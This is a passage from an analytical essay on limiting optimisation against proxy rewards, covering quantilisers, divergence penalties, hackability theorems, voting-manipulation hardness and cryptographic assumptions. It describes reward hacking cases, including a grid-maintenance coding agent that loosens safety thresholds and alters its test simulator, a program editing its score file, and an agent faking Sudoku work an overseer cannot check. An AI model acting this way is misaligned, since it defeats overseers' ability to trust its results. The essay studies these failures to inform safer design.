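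In the earlier example, a system's rate of flattery rose from 50% to 90%. If flattery scores 1 and a plain answer 0, this increase corresponds to λ = 2.2, which multiplies the odds of flattery by nine. Had the system originally flattered people in one answer in a thousand, the same λ would have raised the rate only to about 0.9%. The penalty keeps rare behaviour rare as long as its score isn't much higher than that of ordinary behaviour.

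But suppose that one in a million of the original system's answers exploits a bug that gives a score of 10. Its odds relative to a plain answer rise by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, and the system now gives that answer 99.9% of the time. The designer can prevent this by capping the scores. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than e^λ times as likely as it was in the original system, which gives the quantiliser's guarantee with e^λ in place of 1/q.

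These guarantees limit harm, but they don't ensure that the system does any good. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a lower bound on the true reward itself. They start from the observation that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want under some familiar pattern of behaviour, which they call the base policy. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. Let ΔU and ΔV be the new policy's improvements over it in proxy and true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

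ΔV ≥ (1/r) × [ΔU − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved. It is the average value of P(x)/P₀(x) − 1 over the situations and actions x that the new policy produces. The bound requires that the new policy never does anything that the base policy would never do.

Suppose that r is 0.8, proxy scores follow a bell curve, and the system makes a single choice by quantilising, which makes χ² equal to 1/q − 1. Picking from the top half then guarantees a true reward at least 0.25 standard deviations better than the default, and picking from the top quarter guarantees 0.29. For the top tenth, the guarantee falls just below zero, and for the top hundredth, the bound allows a true reward four standard deviations worse than the default. This is a worst case, but it means that a value of q large enough to keep disasters rare may still be much too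 small to guarantee any improvement on average.

The bound depends on which situations the system gets into and how it acts in them. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of insulin dosing in which the proxy prioritises saving money. The trained policy was only slightly more likely than the base policy to give a little less insulin at each step, but these small changes accumulated until the patients' glucose was far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no type of penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a level of true reward in general. The distinction between situations and actions matters for an agent that works through many steps, but disappears for a chatbot that gives a single reply. Laidlaw and colleagues also prefer χ² to KL divergence because the χ² penalty grows much faster for very unusual behaviour.

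In the insulin simulation, the true reward, in thousands, was −72.6 for the base policy and −599 after training on the proxy without a penalty. With the usual KL penalty on actions it was −73.4, and with a χ² penalty on situations and actions it was −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. For a language model, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced that to 9.16, while a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a χ² penalty to 16.94. So a limited optimiser can do better than both an unlimited one and no optimiser at all. But each result with a penalty comes from the best of several penalty strengths, and finding the best strength requires measuring the true reward.

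### Why a better proxy doesn't remove the need

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the kind of proxy that could make a limit on the optimiser unnecessary. It calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. With an unhackable proxy, raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward, however long the search runs.

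Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values the three equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning only the attic over cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

The proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random, because a less useful robot can then score higher on it. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, gets 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 40% of the time, gets 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true reward.

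Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so a reward is like a uniform slope over the space of these frequencies. If the proxy and the true reward slope in different directions, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and a system that can vary its probabilities freely can make that change. The theorem still applies if the designer allows only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, because such changes exist among those policies too.

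Non-trivial unhackable proxies exist more often for finite sets of policies, because there are gaps between the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition that Skalse and colleagues gave for this case. If the action frequencies of the policies in a finite set do not all lie on one line, then every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The original theorem required only that two of the policies have different frequencies. That isn't enough if, for example, a robot can only choose whether to spend zero, one or two hours on the same chore. Any reward must then rise with the hours, fall with them or stay level, so a proxy that isn't constant either agrees with the true reward completely or reverses it.

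A neural network with finite-precision weights can represent only finitely many policies, so an unhackable proxy may well exist for it. But the theorem doesn't help to find that proxy, and checking a candidate would require knowing how the true reward ranks the policies.

Both theorems compare pairs of policies, so they apply whether or not anyone can find the best policy. A proxy that is NP-hard to maximise can be just as hackable as one that is easy to maximise. But a hackable proxy may do no harm, because the search may never reach the policies it misranks. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. Under it, a policy that neglects the dishes and solves climate change counts against a dishwashing robot's proxy, although the robot is very unlikely to discover that policy. They conclude that to prevent reward hacking, designers must limit the set of policies,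 control the optimisation, or stop optimising rewards altogether.

### How much a safe objective would have to specify

A proxy that sometimes ranks policies wrongly might still lead to a good outcome when maximised. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy would have to contain for this to happen. They consider objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the system brings them about.

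One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy is based on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most of the power cuts are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The proxy improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The designer could rule out both tricks after noticing them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

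In Marklund and colleagues' model, the danger comes from competent pursuit of the wrong objective. A humanoid robot with random control software will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random objective would use all its ability to rearrange the world into something that nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its true reward falls below a threshold, V†, which lies between the true rewards of these two outcomes.

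Let ε be the average true reward from competently maximising a random objective, plus half a standard deviation. For each outcome, consider the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, and let α be the highest such probability for any outcome. If the system maximises its proxy, and its expected true reward is at least V†, the proxy must contain at least

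(1/α) × KL(V†‖ε)

bits of information about the true reward. Here KL(V†‖ε) is the divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that does so with probability ε.

The term 1/α is the *attainability factor*. The designer in effect has to supply a list of safe outcomes long enough to include one that the system can achieve, because any single outcome may be impossible.

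If V† is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If α is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A person's judgement of which of two outcomes is better provides at most one bit, so the designer would need more than two billion such judgements. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. For the coding agent, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

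The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about an almost identical blackout an hour later. People don't have to teach their values one outcome at a time, and Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation. They extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and the rewards of different groups are independent. They argue that the attainability factor can still be enormous, assuming all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable.

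That assumption seems doubtful for broad groups. "The lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" covers a vast number of outcomes, and a competent agent could nearly always achieve one of them, even though any particular one is very unlikely to be attainable. For such a group, α is close to 1, so the attainability factor has almost no effect. The theorem gives a reason to be wary of objectives that don't generalise, but it doesn't establish how much information real human values require.

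It also assumes that the system finds the maximum of its proxy, and someone who relies on hardness could fairly reply that a bounded optimiser won't. But Marklund and colleagues' second result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is about deliberately limiting the optimiser. They use the KL-regularised policy, with a default that picks at random among the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. However few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy within that budget and some pressure λ above zero will make the system do better than this default, provided only that the default policies sometimes differ in true reward.

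For a KL-regularised policy, the rate at which average true reward changes as λ rises equals the covariance between proxy and true reward under the system's current behaviour. If the two tend to rise together under the default behaviour, where λ = 0, a small increase in λ must raise average true reward. The improvement stops where the covariance reaches zero.

Goldilocks' Law is an existence result. It doesn't show that the designer's own proxy is suitable, or give the value of λ at which to stop. To find that value in advance, the designer would have to know how the proxy and the true reward relate in behaviour the system hasn't yet shown.

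### Stopping short of an unknown point

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues for a limit mainly because developers can't tell whether further optimisation will be harmful. Trained models never satisfy their objectives exactly, because networks are finite, training data are only a sample, and training algorithms stop short of the best solution. The objective is also only a proxy for the goal. Whether further optimisation makes the resulting gap harmful depends on the tail of the error, as described earlier. Nobody can work out that tail without a mathematical description of the goal, and developers who had one wouldn't need the proxy.

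So developers can't locate the breaking point beforehand. They might find it by going past it, but *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that a highly capable system would have reasons to resist correction, so the mistake could be irreversible. The paper proposes leaving a safety margin, either by stopping optimisation early or by using a model with too little capacity to go further.

This is a good argument for a margin, but it doesn't determine how wide the margin should be. Any limit might already be past the breaking point, or so far short of it that the system is needlessly weak. *Take Goodhart Seriously* treats the harmful case as a plausible default, because a proxy for human preferences leaves so much out. The mathematical results behind this cover only particular families of distributions. Still, even a developer who thinks irreversible harm is only possible has a reason to stop before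 the evidence turns bad.

A training algorithm that can't find the best model because of computational limits still returns some other model, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* counts the difference between the two models as another source of error. Developers who stop training early create the same kind of error on purpose. The question is then whether developers chose where the search ends or just accepted whatever it returned when it ran out of computing power.

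### What a limit costs

The most obvious objection is that a limited system is less useful. A quantiliser limits how much more likely brilliant actions become, as well as harmful ones. If human researchers would find a cure for a disease in one attempt in a trillion, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will find it in at most one attempt in 10 billion. Marklund and colleagues describe reducing risk without giving up capability as an important open problem. *When to use quantilization* says a quantiliser suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough.

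A designer can recover some of the lost usefulness. MIRI describes a version in which the system has to keep its impact low only within a restricted domain. The designer can also start with a better model, since one that already does excellent research needs little further selection. But repeating the selection can't bring unlimited improvement without giving up the guarantee. If the designer selects the best tenth of a model's actions, trains a new model to imitate them and selects the best tenth again, the ceiling on expected harm rises from ten times the original model's to a hundred times. Some of the lost performance is also just proxy score that has no value. In the insulin simulation, the unlimited system was far worse for patients than the limited one.

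An unsafe default is a more serious problem. If the default does harm one time in 100, the guarantee for a quantiliser with q = 0.01 allows harm every time. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that explores an environment where some states report false rewards, then picks a state at random from those whose reported reward exceeds a threshold and stays there. If 200 states above the threshold are good and another 10 only appear to be, the agent ends up in a false one about 5% of the time. A maximiser would always end up in a false state if one reported the highest reward. With 200 false states and 10 good ones, random choice would fail about 95% of the time.

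A neutral default that treats every option equally isn't safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisers with a uniform default among the decision rules it examines. If most possible outcomes are open only to an agent that has gained power, most of the options in an equally weighted list involve gaining power. A default based on human behaviour avoids this, but it has to be accurate about very rare events. To be 95% confident that the default does harm less than once in 100,000 times, a designer would need about 300,000 independent observations with no harmful ones.

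The default also determines whether the system might hand its task to an unlimited optimiser. An agent designed to settle for a good enough result might still build a maximiser to get it. MIRI argues that a quantiliser will avoid this if building a maximiser is highly unusual under the default. This condition holds if the default is based on what shopkeepers do. But software engineers write and run optimisation programs all the time, so a designer who based the default on them would have to exclude such actions explicitly.

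Competition between developers is harder to deal with, because a limit puts whoever adopts it at a disadvantage. A trading firm that moves from q = 0.01 to q = 0.001 may earn more, while most of the cost of a crash falls on everyone else. Its rivals then have a reason to follow. Developers have a selfish reason to limit optimisation when their own customers would notice the damage, as they would with the language model whose score fell from 16.37 to 9.16. When the harm is rare, delayed or borne by others, developers lack that incentive, so a limit will probably last only if regulators or an agreement between developers hold everyone to it.

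### Chosen limits and limits from intractability

Regulators can enforce a limit only if they can check it. An auditor with access to a quantiliser can read off q and confirm that the system draws its actions from the stated default. For a language model, the auditor can estimate the KL divergence by sampling answers and comparing the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to them. The auditor doesn't need to know the true value for either check, but does need it to judge whether the limit is strict enough.

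When intractability limits optimisation, nobody sets the limit, and an auditor can't locate it from a proof of NP-hardness. A faster algorithm can suddenly loosen the limit, and the people relying on it may not hear about the change. That algorithm wouldn't affect a quantiliser's ceiling, which depends only on q and the default. The ceiling moves when a developer changes q or replaces the default with a newer model whose rate of harm nobody has measured.

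Intractability does have one advantage, however, because nobody can remove it, whereas q is a setting that a careless engineer, a company under pressure or a system with access to its own code could change. A developer could require a digital signature for any change, but that protection would itself rely on a computational problem being hard.

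## Whether hardness in the worst case is hardness in practice

Digital signatures work because forging one is hard for almost every key. NP-hardness is a much weaker property because it concerns only the worst case. It can make an objective safe only if the instances the system encounters are hard, finding a dangerous approximate solution is also hard, and both remain hard as algorithms improve. Voting theorists have studied for more than thirty years whether problems that are hard in theory are hard in real elections. Research on approximation shows how much of the maximum score is hard to reach when a hardness theorem applies, and cryptography shows the conditions for relying on hardness successfully.

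### Making false ballots hard to find

Voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences, which voting theorists call manipulation. Under the single transferable vote (STV) with one winner, voters rank the candidates. Each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choices, until someone has a majority. Suppose 8 voters rank A first, 5 rank B first and A second, and 6 rank C first, B second and A last. B is eliminated, and A beats C by 13 votes to 6. If one of C's supporters had put B first, C would have been eliminated instead and B would have beaten A by 11 votes to 8, giving that voter their second choice rather than their last.

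Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under any voting rule where at least three candidates can win and no single voter decides everything, some voter in some election gains from a false ballot. In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested a way round the theorem, on the idea that a false ballot does no damage if nobody can find it efficiently (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011, *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*). Bartholdi and colleagues gave a rule for which finding such a ballot is NP-hard. Bartholdi and James Orlin soon proved the same for the single transferable vote, which Ireland uses to elect its president.

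In *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) describe the intuition that if a committee chair would need a million years to work out how to fix a vote, then for practical purposes the chair can't fix it. A designer who wants a measure that nobody can game wants the same arrangement, because an honest ballot takes no computation and only a profitable false one is hard to find.

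The hardness depends on having many candidates. With three, a voter can try all six rankings. With 20, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

### Looking for hard elections

In 2007 Vincent Conitzer, Tuomas Sandholm and Jérôme Lang published a method for manipulating single transferable voting (STV). Its worst-case running time grows as 1.62^m, where m is the number of candidates, and 1.62^128 is over 10²⁶. For *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), Walsh wrote a faster search program and ran it on a thousand generated elections for each combination of sizes, up to 128 candidates and 128 other voters. In every election, the program either found a ballot that would elect a randomly chosen candidate or proved that none existed.

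In some of these elections, every ranking was equally likely. In others, Walsh made voters tend to agree, for example by giving the second voter a 50% chance of copying the first. He also used real ballots from a hiring committee at the University of California, Irvine, and from ten teams of scientists who had ranked 32 trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft. To create larger elections, he reused ballots and duplicated candidates, so the largest were partly artificial.

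The search was easy in almost every election. With the number of voters fixed, it grew by about 0.8% for each extra candidate when all rankings were equally likely, and by about 0.1% when voters tended to copy one another. The worst-case bound grows by 62% per candidate. Searches in elections based on real ballots also stayed far below the bound.

The search still became hard when Walsh increased the numbers of voters and candidates together. On a desktop computer of the period, the average search time rose from 3 seconds with 64 of each to about 3 minutes with 128. If the time kept growing exponentially, 256 of each would take about a week, and 512 would take more than 200,000 years. Real elections are too small to take that long, but an AI system might face larger problems, so this evidence doesn't show that every NP-hard task is easy in practice. However, the hardness mainly protected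 elections that were already at little risk, because the search took longest when there were many voters as well as many candidates, and a single ballot then had very little chance of changing the result.

Groups have more influence. In an electorate of 100, about ten people casting identical ballots could elect a randomly chosen candidate roughly half the time. The calculation also became easier as the group grew.

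*Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (Walsh, 2009) uses a simpler rule to explain why hard elections are rare. Some votes weigh more than others, as shareholders' votes do. Each voter vetoes one of three candidates, and the candidate with the smallest total weight of vetoes wins. Working out whether a coalition can elect its favourite is NP-hard, because the coalition may have to divide its vetoes between the two rivals in exactly the right way.

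The other voters usually leave large gaps between the candidates. Once a coalition has enough weight to matter, either almost any sensible way of dividing that weight works or none does. A rough calculation by Walsh suggests that hard cases become exponentially rare as the coalition grows. In simulations with independent voters, a good algorithm solved all 10,000 elections at each setting with very little search.

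Walsh could still construct hard elections. Suppose all the other voters veto the coalition's favourite, with a total weight of 10, and the coalition's own votes have a total weight of 20. If ties go to the coalition, its favourite wins only when each of the two rivals receives vetoes of weight 10, so the coalition has to split its votes exactly in half. Elections like this took much longer to solve. But when Walsh let one of the other voters veto at random, with a vote about as heavy as a coalition member's, the problem became easy again. A designer who wants hard instances therefore has to construct them carefully, and a small change can make them easy.

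### How often a guess succeeds

Friedgut and colleagues asked how often a voter would succeed by guessing. Draw everyone's preferences at random, pick one of the n voters, and replace that voter's ballot with a random one. With three candidates and a rule that treats them all alike, the probability that the voter prefers the new result is at least

Cε²/n,

where C is a constant and ε is the fraction of possible elections whose results would have to change to turn the rule into a dictatorship. This says nothing about computation yet, since a voter with three candidates can try all six ballots. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a similar result for four or more candidates, where the guess consists of shuffling four neighbouring candidates on the ballot. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*,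 then removed the requirement that the rule treat all candidates alike. Many common rules fail that requirement because of the way they break ties.

Theorists call these probabilities non-negligible, meaning only that they shrink no faster than the inverse of some polynomial. For 100 voters and 10 candidates, the lower bound from 2009 is less than one in 10⁵¹, and the more general one from 2011 is less than one in 10³⁴⁴. Mossel and Rácz say their bound is not tight, and the true probability is presumably far higher. The theorems show that no reasonable rule can make successful guesses exponentially rare when preferences are random. We still need experiments like Walsh's to learn whether manipulation is easy in an election of realistic size.

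### Usually easy is not the same as easy on average

Faliszewski and colleagues defended the worst-case results. They objected that findings about how often simple methods succeed were tied to particular distributions of votes, and that frequent success doesn't imply a low average running time. For example, an algorithm that solves all but one in a million elections in a second, but takes a million years on the remaining one, has an average running time of about a year.

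Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) give an extreme example in *Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas*. The halting problem asks whether a computer program will eventually stop, and no algorithm can solve it for every program. Suppose we encode each program as a string of zeros of a unique length, and ask which strings of zeros and ones stand for programs that stop. An algorithm that answers "no" whenever a string contains a one, and gives up otherwise, will be correct for all but one of the 2ⁿ strings of length n. Yet no algorithm can answer correctly for every string.

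To avoid such examples, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein had proposed testing methods on "junta" distributions, which concentrate on hard instances. They hoped that a method that succeeds on these would succeed on any reasonable distribution. Erdélyi and colleagues found that the three basic conditions for a junta are too weak outside voting, because some distributions that meet them make even satisfiability easy.

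Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, explain that if an efficient method for any NP-hard problem gave wrong answers on only polynomially many instances of each size, P would equal NP. So unless P equals NP, hard instances must be numerous, but they can still be a tiny proportion of the total. By padding instances with extra symbols, theorists can construct an NP-complete problem on which a simple method errs for at most about 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of 10,000 bits.

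These objections are correct, so Walsh's experiments don't prove that STV is easy to manipulate on average. But the objections give little help to someone who wants to use hardness as a defence. A voter who can find a profitable false ballot in most of the elections where one exists doesn't need a low average running time, because he can set a time limit and vote honestly when it runs out. An AI system looking for loopholes can do the same. To rely on hardness, a designer would have to show that every efficient method nearly always fails, and neither NP-hardness nor these objections shows that.

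### When the voter lacks information

More recent work suggests that not knowing other people's votes can protect an election from manipulation even when the computation is easy. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (2024), Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to cast false ballots that would benefit the voter under eight voting rules. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received only a summary of the voters' preferences, such as which candidate a majority preferred in each pair.

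The networks gained little under instant runoff (STV with a single winner), although a manipulator who knew every ballot could gain more under it than under some of the other rules. Computational hardness can't explain the small gains, because six candidates allow only 720 possible ballots, and a fully informed voter could check them all. The networks had limited information, which was consistent with many possible elections.

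NP-hardness was also a poor predictor of which rules resisted manipulation. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates every candidate with a below-average score, is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow. The networks still learned to manipulate it profitably under two of the three models that Holliday and colleagues used to generate preferences. Minimax was one of the two most resistant rules overall, even though theorists have long known an efficient way for a single, fully informed voter to manipulate it.

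*Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (Dey, 2016) shows that many common voting rules become intractable to manipulate when the manipulator knows only part of the other votes, though this is again a worst-case result. A proxy might gain similar protection if the system optimising it doesn't know how people will score its work, but a system that can run experiments or ask questions may be able to find out.

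Nobody seems to have established how well large language models manipulate elections by voting strategically. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 600 small elections in which the model sees all the other ballots. A program tries every ballot the model could cast to check whether a different one would have given the model a better result. The paper gives baseline figures for the test but no results from language models.

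### How much of the score a theorem protects

A false ballot either changes the winner or doesn't, but a system can often raise its proxy score gradually, so it matters how close an efficient method can get to the maximum.

Dividing staff into two groups to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible is an example of what computer scientists call Max-Cut. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an algorithm for it that separates, in expectation, at least about 87.8% as many pairs as the best split. If the best split separates 1,000 pairs, their algorithm separates at least 878 in expectation.

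It starts with an easier problem, placing people on the surface of a sphere, usually in many dimensions, instead of in two teams. It tries to put quarrelling people far apart. A quarrelling pair at an angle θ, measured from the centre, scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 1 if they are at opposite points and 0 if they are at the same point. The best total score is at least the number of quarrelling pairs that the best split into teams separates, because the two teams can be placed at opposite poles. This easier problem is called a *semidefinite relaxation*, and an efficient method can solve it almost exactly.

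The algorithm then slices the sphere in half at random and makes each half a team. The slice separates a pair at angle θ with probability θ/π. For every angle, this is at least 0.878 times the pair's score in the relaxation. The ratio is lowest at about 134 degrees, where the pair scores about 0.845 and the slice separates it about 74% of the time. Adding up all the pairs gives the 87.8% guarantee.

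Unless P equals NP, the Unique Games Conjecture implies that this guarantee is essentially the best any efficient method can give. Aaronson explains that semidefinite relaxation marks a similar limit for many other optimisation problems. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone amid rumours that an AI system had proved the conjecture. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz explains in a lecture on OpenAI's proof how two standard codes had held up earlier attempts, and how the AI overcame this obstacle with a new code based on trees (Aaronson 2026, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*).

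In the manager's problem, this theorem concerns only the last 122 of the 1,000 pairs. If harm begins at 700, the theorem offers no protection, because the algorithm can reach 700 on any network. If harm begins at 950, no efficient method is guaranteed to reach it on every network, but one may well reach it on the networks that actually arise. The algorithm's guarantee also improves when the best split is nearly perfect. If the best split separates 99% of all the quarrelling pairs, the algorithm separates at least 93.6% of them on average.

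Other problems are far harder to approximate. One is finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. Building on work by Johan Håstad, David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks of n people with such a group of size n^0.9 from networks with none larger than n^0.1. For a million people, these sizes are about 250,000 and 4. The theorem concerns how the difficulty grows with n, so it doesn't settle how hard the problem is for exactly a million people. But it does imply that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed percentage of the best score on every network.

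Another example comes from lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The *closest vector problem* is to find the grid point nearest to a given target. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* lists a proof that it is NP-hard to approximate the distance to that point within a polynomial factor, and Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* also mentions this result. The error an efficient method might have to accept therefore grows with the number of dimensions.

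A proxy with this structure would protect more of the score than Max-Cut does, but only in the worst case. A problem that is extremely hard to approximate in general can still be trivial on the instances a system encounters. Suppose each pair of people in a network of a million knows each other with probability one half, and someone then introduces 250,000 of them to one another. Each member of that group will know about 625,000 people, and everyone else about 500,000, so anyone can find the group by listing the 250,000 people with the most acquaintances.

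### Hardness by design

Cryptographers can aim for average-case hardness because they choose the distribution of instances. They also have less reason to worry about approximation, because a verifier will reject a signature that is only nearly correct, whereas a system that gets 88% of the best proxy score may already be doing harm.

These schemes don't rely on NP-hardness. Few theorists think factoring is NP-hard. Lattice encryption relies on approximate problems that permit large errors, and Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev showed in 2005 that the closest vector problem is very unlikely to be NP-hard when errors that large are allowed. But Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that an efficient method for certain random lattice problems would also solve the worst instances of other lattice problems. The designer still has to assume that those worst instances are hard, but if they are, the random ones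 are too.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, applied this approach to machine learning. An attacker can often cause an image classifier to make a mistake by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. Most work on provable defences tries to show that no such change exists. Garg and colleagues asked whether it could be enough that no attacker can find one.

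Garg and colleagues constructed a learning task in which each input carries a digital signature, stored with enough redundancy that small changes can't alter it. If the input and signature don't match, the classifier reports tampering. A signature is shorter than the input it protects, so some altered inputs will match the original signature by coincidence, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could find one. An attacker with realistic computing power would have to break the signature scheme. Garg and colleagues also proved that a task like this can resist the second attacker but not the first only if some problems in NP are hard on average, so assuming only worst-case hardness isn't known to be enough.

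The result shows that hardness can protect a learned measure when it is deliberately built in. But the protection depends on a trustworthy party signing each input before the attacker can touch it. A camera could sign photographs as it takes them, but nobody can sign the good consequences of an AI system's future actions in advance. An overseer could sign each piece of work after approving it, which would stop the system from forging approval, but the system could still get approval for bad work.

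### How an assumption can weaken

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, so governments and companies are moving to systems based on lattices. The American lattice standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. According to *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026), one describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The proofs are machine-checked.

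The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, whose regular patterns allow shorter keys and faster calculation. It runs in quasi-polynomial time. For n = 1,024, a typical quasi-polynomial function, n raised to the power log₂ n, equals 2¹⁰⁰, while the exponential function 2ⁿ equals 2¹⁰²⁴. These figures illustrate growth rates, not the attack's actual running time, but they show how much security an assumption can lose to a method that isn't yet practical.

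The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve and advises organisations to keep moving to systems designed to resist quantum computers. NIST, the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

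Other problems became easier in the same season. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a faster method for the subset-sum problem, which is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total. The coalition that had to split its vetoes exactly in half faced a problem of this kind. For n numbers, the new method takes about 2^(0.49n) steps and the standard one about 2^(0.5n), so the new method is roughly twice as fast for a coalition of 100. The same list includes a polynomial-time method for scheduling on three identical machines. A designer who had relied on that problem having no efficient method would have lost the protection at once. The discovery shows that the problem was never NP-hard unless P equals NP, but nobody could have been sure of that beforehand.

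Cryptographers prepare for such losses. They let outsiders attack a scheme for years before adopting it, choose keys longer than the best known attack requires, and keep alternatives ready. If an attack improves, they can often lengthen the keys or switch to another scheme without changing what honest users are trying to do. But a hospital that relied on the difficulty of scheduling to keep an AI system safe could make the problem harder only by changing the task, which would also make good schedules harder to find.

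## Whether loopholes are easier to find than the intended result

A hardness theorem applies only to the intended task, so a designer who relies on difficulty to make a proxy safe also needs to know how hard the loopholes are to find compared with the intended solution.

### A search with two ways to finish

Suppose a system tries options at random, and each try has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of finding a real solution and a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a loophole that also passes the test. The chance of finding something at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of finding it on each try. After 1,000 tries, that is about 0.1% for a real solution and 9.5% for a loophole. After 100,000 tries, it is about 9.5% for a real solution and over 99.99% for a loophole. If the system stops at the first option that passes, it will end with a loophole about 99% of the time, because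 loopholes are 100 times as common as real solutions.

Suppose the designer switches to a harder problem, where real solutions and loopholes are both a hundred times rarer. The system needs a hundred times as many tries to have the same chance of finding either, but it still finds a loophole first 99% of the time. If it is limited to 1,000 tries, its chance of finding a loophole drops to about 0.1%, but its chance of finding a real solution drops to 0.001%. The system is safer but nearly useless. Making only the loopholes rarer would be much better. If they turned up once in 100 million tries, and real solutions still turned up once in a million, the system would find a real solution first 99% of the time.

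Many loopholes don't get harder to exploit when the task gets harder. If a program can edit the file that records its score, the same edit works whether the task is to sort ten names or to find the shortest route through 10,000 cities. In such cases, choosing an NP-hard task makes the intended result harder to achieve without making cheating harder.

The ratio depends on what language models have learnt as well as on the task, because they don't try options at random. Nobody knows how to calculate it in advance, so researchers have to measure how often models cheat.

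### A judge who can't tell the difference

Even a capable judge can reward a loophole if she can't tell that it has been used. Suppose a teacher wants to reward good original essays. Writing one takes a student ten hours, and copying one from an obscure journal takes ten minutes. The teacher writes better than any of her students, but she hasn't read the journal, so she gives both essays the same mark. Her marking then favours copying, because it takes less time. She could mark down every essay that looks suspiciously good, but that would also punish students who did their own work.

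Christiano calls this the problem of informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent that sets the reward for a weaker one. This works if the weaker agent can't predict any difference between the reward and the true value of its work. But the weaker agent may know something about how it produced the work that the stronger one doesn't, just as a student knows where an essay came from when the teacher may not.

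In one of Arbital's examples, the weaker agent has to fill in some squares of a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions, so that the puzzle remains solvable. An honest agent solves the whole puzzle and hands over part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but will probably reach a different solution, and so can't tell whether the agent's squares can be completed. An agent that fills in squares without any obvious clash would get the same reward for much less work. On large grids, this cheating is hard to detect because deciding whether a partly filled Sudoku has a solution is NP-complete.

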